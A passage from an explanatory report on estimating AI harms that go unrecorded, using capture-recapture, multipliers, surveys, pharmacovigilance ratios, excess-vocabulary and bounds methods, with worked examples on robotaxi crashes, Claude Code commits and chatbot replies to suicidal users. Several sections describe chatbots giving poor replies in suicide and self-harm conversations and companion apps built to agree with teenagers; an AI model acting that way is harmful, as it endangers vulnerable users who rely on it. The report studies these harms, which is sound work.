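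The evidence is much weaker for other companies, because Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage data. In comments on the order's renewal, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, to keep a single record per crash, and to stop companies from withholding entire written accounts. NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 models to automatically notify their makers of reportable crashes.

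Jang has tried a method that needs no mileage. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one that strikes and one that is struck, so averaged over all human drivers, the two roles are equally common. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but there were so few crashes that the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45.

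A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often. That does not seem to be true of Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. Nobody can check this for companies that do not publish their mileage.

Mandatory reports also depend on what companies choose to disclose. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. Even an accurate account can be worded to favour the company. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified only seven of them from the companies' accounts.

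## How can harms that were never recorded be estimated?

For most AI harms other than robotaxi crashes, researchers have only an incomplete count and little to check it against. People who study diseases, crimes and drug reactions have worked with incomplete counts for decades and have several methods for estimating what is missing. All of these methods need some information from outside the count.

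### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, letting them go and later making a second catch. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, explain the reasoning. Let N be the unknown number of fish, n1 the size of the first catch, n2 the size of the second, and m the number of fish in the second catch that have tags. If tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others, their share of the second catch should match their share of the lake:

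m / n2 = n1 / N

N = n1 × n2 / m

If ecologists tag 100 fish in a lake and later catch 50, 10 of which have tags, then about a fifth of the lake's fish are tagged, so the lake has about 500 fish.

Two lists of cases can take the place of the two catches. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, estimated how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Checked reports from hospitals gave 64 cases. Staff also read the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients and found 31 cases, 12 of which were among the 64. The formula gives 64 × 31 / 12, or about 165. A standard adjustment for small numbers lowers this to 159, with a 95% confidence interval of 120 to 263. The interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the 12 patients on both lists.

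The team's preferred estimate also uses the sampled patients who had no recurrence. Hospitals had reported no recurrence for 188 of the 200 sampled patients, but 19 of those 188 (10%) had had one. Applying that share to all 965 patients without a hospital report gives a total of about 162 recurrences, with an interval of 130 to 204. Hospitals had therefore reported only about 40% of recurrences.

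*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual assumptions. The population must stay the same during the study, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the lists must be independent, meaning that a case on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Independence often fails. For example, death certificates and hospital discharge records are both more likely to include severe cancers, so they share more cases than they would by chance. This makes the overlap, m, too large and the estimated total, N, too small. Lists from clinics that serve separate districts share few patients, so N comes out too large.

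Doerfler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their 200 patients at random, so what the hospitals chose to report did not affect who was in the sample.

Researchers must also recognise when two entries describe the same case, even when incident databases describe it in different words. Berenberg and Bagrow applied the method to collections of cause-and-effect statements that people had phrased in many ways, so software had to decide which phrases meant the same thing. They estimated that the collections covered 0.198% of the cause-and-effect links that people would name, plus or minus 0.174 percentage points. With so little overlap, a few missed matches would change the estimate a lot.

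### Claude Code's missing commits

The October 2025 data from Khosravani and Mockus make it possible to try the formula on Claude Code. They found 28,154 commits through its bot account and 843,795 through signatures in commit messages, with 21,971 commits in both groups:

N = 28,154 × 843,795 / 21,971 ≈ 1.08 million

The two searches found about 850,000 different commits, and 78% of the bot-account commits also have a signature. If 78% of all Claude Code commits have one, the formula turns the 843,795 signed commits into an estimated total of 1.08 million. About 231,000 commits would then have neither a signature nor a link to the bot account.

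That total is probably too low, because the two traces tend to occur together. A developer who keeps the tool's default settings is likely to leave both, and one who removes the bot's name may well remove the signature too. Signatures are therefore more common on bot-account commits than on other commits. If only 40% of the other commits had a signature, the total would be about 2.1 million.

Some commits also had no chance of being on either list. Developers can commit under their own names and delete the signature, as OpenClaw's developers mostly did. The three numbers in the formula would be the same however many of these commits there were.

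False matches make the estimate too high. If only 75% of the signature matches are correct, as in the hand-checked sample, and all the commits that appear in both groups are genuine, the estimate falls to about 811,000. So 1.08 million is too low only if the formula misses more than about 270,000 commits, which seems likely because the traces are easy to remove.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, show how to correct for false matches. In an earlier analysis of the Atlanta patients, they used the random sample to estimate what share of the hospitals' reports were correct. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI detectors, their correction requires an error rate from the same kind of material.

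A random sample would help with Claude Code too. Researchers could pick commits at random from public projects and ask the developers how they wrote them. Some developers would forget or refuse to answer, but the sample would include commits that show no trace of Claude Code. For chatbot conversations, only the companies have the full set of records to sample from.

### Three or more lists

With a third list, researchers can check whether the first two are independent. Suppose three invented lists, A, B and C, contain these cases:

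| | On A and B | Only on A | Only on B | On neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not on C | 40 | 80 | 80 | ? |

Lists A and B have 160 cases each and share 60, so the two-list formula gives a total of 427. But list C includes 40 cases that both A and B missed. C also includes 20 cases that are in A but not B, 20 that are in B but not A, and 20 that are in both. If A and B were independent, C would therefore include only 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 cases that both missed. The actual number is twice that, so A and B tend to miss the same cases. Outside C, 80 cases are only in A, 80 are only in B, and 40 are in both. If the number that both missed is also twice as high there, 2 × 80 × 80 / 40 = 320 cases are on no list. Adding the 300 recorded cases gives a total of 620.

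The weak point is the assumption that lists A and B are related in the same way among cases missing from list C as among cases on it. A fourth list would allow a weaker assumption, but the cases on no list would still be unknown.

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to a record that resembles the AI databases. The Missing Migrants Project, which a UN agency runs, collects reports of migrants who died or went missing at sea. From 2014 to 2025 it recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths on this route. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, non-governmental groups, and the media. They estimate that 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths occurred. By these estimates,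 the project recorded 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because it was more likely to miss small incidents.

The four lists are not fully separate, because the same staff compiled them all. If the staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency, they may not have added a newspaper report about it. Zens and Sigman therefore assume that, for each incident, the staff noted nearly every type of source that had reported it.

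### Why two AI databases are not enough

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The two obvious sources to compare, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, are far from independent because both depend on the news. Both are likely to include a widely covered harm and to miss one that no journalist covers.

The formula could badly underestimate harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases and the OECD monitor had three. If all three were among the six, the formula would give 6 × 3 / 3 = 6, implying that none were missing. Even if the databases shared only one case, the estimate would be 18. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were about 4 million harmful conversations, almost none of which had a chance of reaching either database.

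Researchers already do some of the work needed for a better attempt. Li and colleagues combined two databases, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combined three and removed the duplicates. The number of duplicates between two databases is m in the formula. Because the AI Incident Database groups several reports under one incident, researchers could also sort its sources as Zens and Sigman did, for example into news stories and court filings. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would make it less dependent on the press. But harms that build up over months would probably still be missing from every list.

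### Multipliers

If researchers know what share of cases gets into a record, they can simply divide:

estimated cases = recorded cases / share recorded

The total number of cases can be estimated by dividing the number recorded by the share of cases that the record includes. If the record includes one case in 20, this means multiplying by 20. Waymo uses a multiplier of 1.47 to correct for crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police.

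Public health agencies use this method for food poisoning. They picture the cases as a pyramid, with everyone who falls ill at the bottom and the few cases that a laboratory confirms at the top. AFDO's *A peek behind the curtain* (2024), a presentation from an association of food and drug officials, lists the steps from illness to confirmation. A sick person has to seek medical care and provide a specimen, and a laboratory has to run the right test and get a correct result. Researchers multiply the shares of cases that pass each step, then divide the number of confirmed cases by that product, as Desta and colleagues did for COVID-19 in Toronto.

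The CDC, the main US public health agency, estimates that six major foodborne germs made 9.9 million Americans ill in 2019 (*Estimates*). The study behind that figure, *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, starts from observed illnesses and adjusts for underdiagnosis and other factors.

Estimates of foodborne infections by Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011) show how much multipliers can differ. They started with about 41,900 confirmed Salmonella infections a year and estimated 29 infections for each confirmed one. After they removed infections caught abroad or from something other than food, about 1 million were left. Listeria had 808 confirmed cases but a multiplier of only 2.1, because it makes people so ill that doctors usually find it, and the final estimate was about 1,600. Salmonella had 52 times as many confirmed cases as Listeria, but about 650 times as many estimated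 ones. Using the same multiplier for both would have missed most of that difference.

The share of AI harms that gets recorded probably varies at least as much. A death that leads to a lawsuit is more likely to be recorded than harm from bad advice followed at home, just as a Listeria infection is more likely to be recorded than mild food poisoning. But for most AI harms, nobody has measured this share. The multiplier of five to ten for AI-linked software flaws, for example, is only an informed guess.

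### Starting from the population

AFDO also describes starting with a whole population and scaling down. Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbot conversations. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots and got about 12 million such conversations in 2025. They then estimated that the chatbot's reply was bad 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that, which gave about 4 million harmful conversations.

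The percentages of bad replies are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, and chatbots may do better in typical ones. If bad replies were a tenth as common in practice, the estimate would fall to 400,000.

The trend is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction and their estimates of use by a factor of 1.5. They found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, the direction was unclear.

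Turning this result into a multiplier for future years would be a mistake. Dividing 4 million conversations by the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database gives a multiplier of about 670,000, so one more news story would add that many conversations to the estimate.

### Asking victims

Surveys can measure how much goes unreported. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews methods that combine a survey with a known total. Suppose a city's hospitals treated 300 people who inject drugs for an overdose last year, and 15% of a random sample of the city's people who inject drugs say they were treated there for an overdose that year. The city then has about 300 / 0.15 = 2,000 people who inject drugs. The same calculation would work for AI harms if a survey could find out what share of victims had reported their harm to a particular database.

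Criminologists estimate unreported crime by asking a random sample of the public whether they have been victims of a crime and whether anybody told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2022*, from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, estimated that roughly 42% of violent crimes and 32% of property crimes were reported to the police, so the totals were about 2.4 and 3.1 times the numbers reported. Victims report fraud much less often. Anderson (2021), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* that only about 5% of victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. That is about 20 victims for each one who complained, and there is little reason to expect victims of AI scams to report more often.

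Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms common enough for a survey to detect, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Surveys could also work for some scams, although a victim may not know that the voice on the phone was cloned. They would miss people who don't know that a biased algorithm was the reason they were refused a loan. Victims can seldom say which company's model was involved, so surveys are better for estimating how common a type of harm is than for comparing systems.

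Surveys can greatly overestimate rare harms because false reports can outnumber real ones. Suppose an AI system has seriously harmed 1 person in 1,000, and 1% of everyone else mistakenly says yes when asked whether it has seriously harmed them. A survey of 10,000 people would then find about 10 real victims and 100 false ones. The estimate would be 11 times too high, and a larger survey would have the same error.

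### Reports of drug reactions

Regulators learn about many adverse drug reactions from reports by doctors, patients and companies. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that measured how many reactions such systems miss. The median estimate was 94%, and half of the estimates were between 82% and 98%. To estimate the true number of reactions, regulators would have to multiply the number of reports by about 6 if the system misses 82% of them and by 50 if it misses 98%, so 100 reports could mean about 600 reactions or 5,000.

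Because the number of reports is so hard to interpret, drug-safety researchers often look at proportions instead. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number that link it to anything else, and c and d are the corresponding counts for all other drugs. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) gives the example of rifabutin, an antibiotic. Of 55 British reports about it, 41 (75%) concerned uveitis, a painful inflammation of the eye. For all other drugs, the share was 754 out of 592,712, or 0.13%. The PRR was 586, a clear sign of a problem, and calculating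 it didn't require knowing how many people had taken the drug.

If people report every reaction to one drug ten times as often as they report reactions to other drugs, a and b both grow tenfold and the PRR stays the same. But the PRR also stays the same if the drug causes three times as many reactions of every kind, so it can't be used to detect that increase.

Researchers could calculate proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for AI systems, since many incident records name both a system and a type of harm. A high ratio could show that one chatbot has an unusual problem with, say, medical advice, but not which chatbot is safest overall. The ratio would also mislead if publicity made people more likely to report one kind of harm from one system. After a widely reported lawsuit about a chatbot and a suicide, for example, people might look for similar cases involving that chatbot and pay less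 attention to its rivals.

Publicity can greatly increase the number of harms reported. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a scare in New Zealand after the maker of a thyroid medicine changed the tablets' inactive ingredients. The country had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the scare began. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. Some patients may well have felt worse, but the 2,000-fold rise in the rate of reports is very weak evidence about the medicine's effects.

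### Active monitoring

Regulators can search insurance claims and medical records for everyone who took a drug, rather than wait for reports. This was useful for dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. Many reports of serious bleeding soon followed, but doctors had less reason to report bleeding from the older drug, warfarin, because they had known for decades that warfarin causes it.

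Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, used insurance and administrative data to compare new users of dabigatran and warfarin. For every 100,000 days of treatment, there were 1.6 cases of bleeding in the stomach or gut with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. The reports had made dabigatran, the newer drug, look worse, although its recorded rate in these data was lower.

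However, this first comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. Graham, Reichman and colleagues (2015) later made that adjustment for more than 134,000 older Americans in *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran or Warfarin for Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation*. They found 28% more major bleeding in the stomach or gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but far less bleeding in the brain. So active monitoring can solve the reporting problem and still give the wrong answer if the users of two products differ.

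An AI company could monitor its systems in a similar way by checking a random sample of conversations. OpenAI's figures on suicidal users are an example. To compare companies, researchers would need to use the same definitions and tests for each and adjust for differences between users. A companion app popular with lonely teenagers may see more conversations about self-harm than an office assistant, even if its replies are better.

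### AI medical devices

Medical devices are one area where reports of AI harms already go to a regulator. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports in the FDA's database of device problems to a group of 823 AI devices. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of the reports. Two of the most prominent were a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

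Products with more recorded harms may have more faults or more users than others, or their errors may be easier to notice. A patient can check a strange glucose reading with a second meter, and a laboratory can repeat a test. But if software and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for months, and whoever records the error may blame the radiologist or nobody.

Babic and colleagues conclude that the system is not adequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Its categories suit a device that breaks or injures someone but are a poor fit for software that gradually becomes less accurate because its new patients differ from those in its training data. Multiplying the 943 reports by 17, to match the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, would therefore make little sense, and most of the devices would still have an estimate of zero.

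### Excess deaths

Another group of methods does not need anyone to identify individual cases:

excess = observed number − expected number

The World Health Organization (2022) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Countries had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. The excess includes people who died of undiagnosed infections or because hospitals were full, minus any deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as road deaths.

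An estimate of excess deaths depends on the forecast of expected deaths. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany. Its researchers then changed how they projected earlier trends, without recounting the deaths, and the estimate fell to 122,000.

For most AI harms, the excess over the expected number of cases would be too small to detect. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If the underlying risk stayed constant, chance would still often move that total by up to about 430 in either direction. Several hundred deaths due to chatbots could therefore go unnoticed, and a larger rise could have many other causes.

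The number of GitHub security advisories jumped in 2026, but the cause is unclear. The increase could come from flawed AI-written code, better searches for old flaws, or both.

Researchers can sometimes test an excess method by hiding cases they know about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) estimates the share of crashes that involved animals from the circumstances of the crashes, without relying on whether the police recorded an animal. The estimated share minus the recorded share is the share that went unrecorded. The researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the known wildlife crashes as ordinary ones and compared the estimated gap with the true one. Horikawa and colleagues tested AI detectors in a similar way by removing the signatures from known AI commits. Such tests show whether a method can find hidden cases that resemble the known ones,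 but not whether the cases that were never recorded do resemble them.

### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of excess deaths to vocabulary in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They wanted to know how many scientists use language models to write abstracts. This measures AI use, not harm, but undisclosed use is hard to count for the same reasons as unrecorded harm.

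One study analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, it compared the share of 2024 abstracts containing that word with the share projected from the years before ChatGPT. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. During the pandemic, the words that appeared more often than expected were mostly about the subject, such as the names of diseases. In 2024 they were mostly stylistic, which is better explained by a change in how people write than by a change in what they study.

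To estimate how many abstracts involved AI, the researchers chose groups of these words and compared the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a group with the expected share. The gap was 13.5 percentage points, so they concluded that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. In some countries, fields and journals, the figure reached about 40%. These are minimum figures because an AI-assisted abstract without any of the chosen words doesn't add to the gap.

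This method works without signatures or watermarks, but it still depends on words typical of AI, which authors can remove. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in abstracts soon after people began pointing it out as a sign of AI in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. Authors may have edited out the best-known words or chosen models that use them less.

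Suppose scientists use AI for 30% of abstracts, and 45% of those abstracts contain a telltale word they would otherwise lack. The excess is 13.5% of all abstracts. If scientists learn to avoid the words and the 45% falls to 20%, the excess drops to 6%, although just as many scientists are using AI. Researchers can look for new telltale words, but they will tend to find them late, because a word has to become common before it stands out.

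The method could also overcount AI-assisted writing. People who read a lot of AI-written text may start to use the words that are unusually common in it, and the method would then count some of their own writing as AI-assisted. That would be a small problem for 2024, when the change in word use was recent and sudden. It will become harder to rule out over time, as writing from before ChatGPT becomes a poorer guide to how people would write without it.

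## What can be concluded when the unrecorded share is unknown?

For most AI harms, nobody has the second list, survey or random sample needed to estimate the missing cases. Researchers can still narrow the range of possible answers and work out how uneven the recording would have to be to overturn a result.

### Bounds

The Vibe Security Radar linked 74 software flaws to AI coding tools through their signatures. If the true number is five to ten times higher, as Zhao guesses, the tally includes between 10% and 20% of the real cases:

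74 / 0.20 = 370

74 / 0.10 = 740

If the share could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the range widens to between 148 and 1,480.

In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), the economists Manski and Molinari call it misguided to report a single number that depends on poorly justified assumptions. They use partial identification, an approach Manski helped develop. A researcher starts with what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions, beginning with the most credible, and reports the whole range of answers that remain possible.

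We can conclude very little about the software flaws from the data alone. Zhao told The Register that the 74 cases are a lower bound, and that the team's not detecting AI involvement in the other 50,000 or so vulnerabilities does not mean that humans wrote them. So the true number is between 74 and about 50,000, if the 74 are correct. It is safe to assume that an AI tool did not cause a flaw in code older than the tool, and this would lower the upper limit a lot. The range of 370 to 740 depends on the much stronger assumption behind Zhao's guess.

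Manski and Molinari worked through a similar problem in April 2020. New York State had tested 1.7% of its population, and 40.8% of those tests were positive. Anywhere from none to all of the other 98.3% could have been infected. They assumed that positive results were always right, but that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most places reserved tests for people with symptoms or a known contact. The infection rate among untested people was then at most 40.8% plus 40% of the remaining 59.2%, or 64.5%. For the whole state, the range was 0.8% to 64.5%.

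Even a range this wide can rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the same method showed that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases. An upper limit on the rate of harm would be hard to find there, because the databases do not record the uses that went well. An AI company could find an upper limit for its own conversations by reviewing those its software flags as risky, provided that unflagged conversations go wrong no more often than flagged ones. If 5% of the flagged conversations contain bad replies, the rate for all conversations is at most 5%.

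### When a ranking reverses

Bounds on a total do not settle which system caused more of it. Claude Code has 49 of the recorded flaws and GitHub Copilot 15, but Copilot has the larger true total if:

Copilot's recording probability / Claude Code's recording probability < 15 / 49 = 31%

If the tally included between 10% and 20% of each tool's flaws, Claude Code would have 245 to 490 flaws and Copilot 75 to 150. Claude Code would still have more even if the tally included 20% of its flaws and only 10% of Copilot's. But Zhao's estimate is for all tools together, and the share for any one tool could be far outside that range.

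Suppose the true total is 370 and all 296 missing flaws came from these two tools. Copilot and Claude Code would tie at 180 flaws each if Copilot had caused 165 of the missing ones and Claude Code 131. Copilot would lead if it had caused more than about 56% of the missing flaws. If the true total were 740, the threshold would be about 53%. The more flaws are missing, the less Claude Code's lead of 34 recorded flaws matters.

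Copilot could plausibly fall below the 31% threshold. If the tracker catches flaws from Copilot's agent as often as it catches Claude Code's, but never catches flaws from Copilot's untraceable inline suggestions, then Copilot has the larger total whenever its agent causes less than 31% of its flaws. The counts are also small, so the ratio of 3.3 is uncertain. Even if the flaws were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.8 to 5.8, and at 1.8 the threshold rises to 55%.

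Comparing harm rates also requires exposure, which here means how much code each tool wrote. The threshold becomes 31% multiplied by Claude Code's use relative to Copilot's:

| Claude Code's use relative to Copilot's | Copilot has the higher flaw rate if its recording probability, relative to Claude Code's, is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 31% |
| 2 times | 61% |
| 3.3 times | 100% |
| 5 times | 153% |

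If Claude Code wrote five times as much code as Copilot, Copilot would have the higher flaw rate unless its flaws were at least 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as Claude Code's. That seems unlikely, because Claude Code leaves more signatures.

### The E-value and selection bias

Epidemiologists have a standard way to ask how strong a bias must be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 for confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. For example, coffee drinkers might have more lung cancer because more of them smoke. The E-value is the smallest strength that such a factor would need in its links with both cause and outcome to explain the result completely:

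E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. If one group has twice the risk, the E-value is 3.4. To account for the whole difference, a factor would have to be about 3.4 times as common in the higher-risk group and raise the risk 3.4-fold, or be weaker in one respect and stronger in the other.

Confounding can mislead researchers even when they have recorded every case, so it is a different problem from selection bias. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derived a counterpart for studies that include only part of a population. Suppose researchers compare two coding tools using only signed commits, and tool A appears worse. Inexperienced developers might introduce more problems and also differ in how often they leave signatures. Four ratios describe the possible bias:

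- **a** and **c**: how many times as often inexperienced developers' commits contain problems, for tool A and tool B respectively.
- **b**: how many times as common inexperienced developers are among A's signed commits as among its unsigned ones.
- **d**: how many times as common they are among B's unsigned commits as among its signed ones.

The observed risk ratio can exceed the true one by at most this factor:

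(a × b) / (a + b − 1) × (c × d) / (c + d − 1)

If all four ratios are equal, each must be at least √RR + √(RR − √RR) to explain the whole result.

Smith and VanderWeele applied this method to a Brazilian study in which the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73.1 times as high after infection with the Zika virus. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. For a factor such as poor access to medical care to explain away the result, all four ratios would have to be 16.6. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, they would have to be 6.7. Smith and VanderWeele conclude that selection bias is very unlikely to account for the link.

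Results about AI code are more fragile. In the study of signed commits by Liu and colleagues, the worst tool introduced problems 1.97 times as often as the best. Four ratios of about 2.2 would be enough to erase this difference. Beginners could easily introduce twice as many problems as experts, but they would also have to be overrepresented among one tool's signed commits and underrepresented among the other's. This could happen if one tool signs by default, the other doesn't, and mostly experts change the default. If signed commits were riskier than unsigned ones for both tools, only a and b would matter, and both would have to be about 3.4.

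The formula does not work for the 49 and 15 flaws because it assumes that, once the tool and the unmeasured factor are known, having a flaw does not affect whether a commit is included in the study. A list of flaws contains only flawed commits, so the simpler threshold of 31% is the right test. The formula also assumes no confounding and no misclassified cases. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the method to cover selection bias, confounding and misclassification together, which would help where false attributions are common.

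Correcting for unequal detection can itself introduce selection bias. In 1978, Horwitz and Feinstein suspected that doctors were finding more cancers of the womb lining in women who took oestrogen because they examined these women more. So they compared only women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure, and the odds ratio fell from 11.98 to 2.30. But oestrogen and cancer can both cause the symptoms that lead to such a procedure, so the restriction distorted the comparison. Smith and VanderWeele calculate that this distortion could explain the whole drop only if, among women who did not take oestrogen, cancer was more than 5.2 times as common in those who had the procedure as in those who did not. Comparing coding tools only in projects that had paid for a security audit could be biased in the same way if projects tend to order audits after they find flaws.

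### A method for trends

Policymakers often need to know whether a harm is getting worse. In their method, Mengesha and colleagues start by defining who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as harm, and the period covered. In their chatbot example, the conversations at risk are those where US users seek support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the harm is a poor reply, and the period is a calendar year.

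The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurement is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise, the two trends determine a label:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
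| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The labels describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" harm can be enormous and still growing.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three of their five examples, including investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers tried to deceive. Attempts could have grown faster or more slowly than successful scams.

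They did classify the chatbot example:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Poor replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Poor replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the label is "mitigating". The team's simulation gives this label a weight of 58.6%, although with the team's inputs about 82% of runs come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating. The gap between those shares, about 68 points, measures how well the runs agree on a direction. The team divides the 68 points between the two labels and assigns the remaining weight to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore cautious, though it depends on the team's rough guesses about how wrong each estimate could be.

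### Testing the chatbot estimate

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have suicidal conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to every company and every week of both years, so the threefold rise in conversations comes entirely from the rise in the number of users.

The 0.15% could easily be wrong. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases, and because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the total. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. But this error would not affect the trend in harm per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of conversations by an estimated share of poor replies, so halving the 0.15% would halve the conversations and the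 poor replies in both years and leave the ratio of 0.56 unchanged.

That ratio depends almost entirely on the assumption that the share of poor replies fell from 60% to 8% by October 2025. Both shares come from unusually difficult conversations. OpenAI also counts any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines, which is a stricter standard than the team's definition of harm.

OpenAI's other results suggest a smaller improvement. The fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. If poor replies fell by 52% in October 2025 and had not fallen before then, harm per conversation would have dropped by about 19% between the two years, instead of 44%. With the same allowances for error, the weight on "mitigating" would fall from 59% to about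 18%.

Other companies' chatbots are less of a threat to the result. ChatGPT had roughly 65% of the market in 2025. If it improved as much as the team assumed while all its competitors stayed at 60% poor replies, harm per conversation would still have fallen by nearly 30%. For the average not to fall, the competitors would have had to give poor replies almost every time. However, harm could worsen in one group even as the average falls. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps designed to agree with them.

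Yearly totals also hide changes within a year. Under the team's assumptions, poor replies rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to perhaps 640,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 in December. The yearly total rose 1.7-fold, even though the number of poor replies was falling steeply by the end of 2025.

### When the bias changes

A change in recording probability distorts a comparison over time:

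growth in recorded harms = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in recording probability

Publicity can change how likely a poor reply is to be recorded. Recorded cases of this chatbot harm tripled while the estimated harm grew 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, a poor reply became 1.8 times as likely to be recorded. That increase could be chance, since only two cases were recorded in the first year, but lawsuits and news coverage would also raise the likelihood.

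New detectors can change the share of cases that are recorded. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was adjusting its software because the software had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time. If better software raised the flagged share of users from 0.15% to 0.30%, suicidal conversations would seem to have doubled even if users were no more distressed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

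A change in what people must report, or in how an agency sorts reports, can make the number of recorded harms rise or fall suddenly. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI, which listed about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. There is no matching figure for 2024, but people may still have made such complaints that year.

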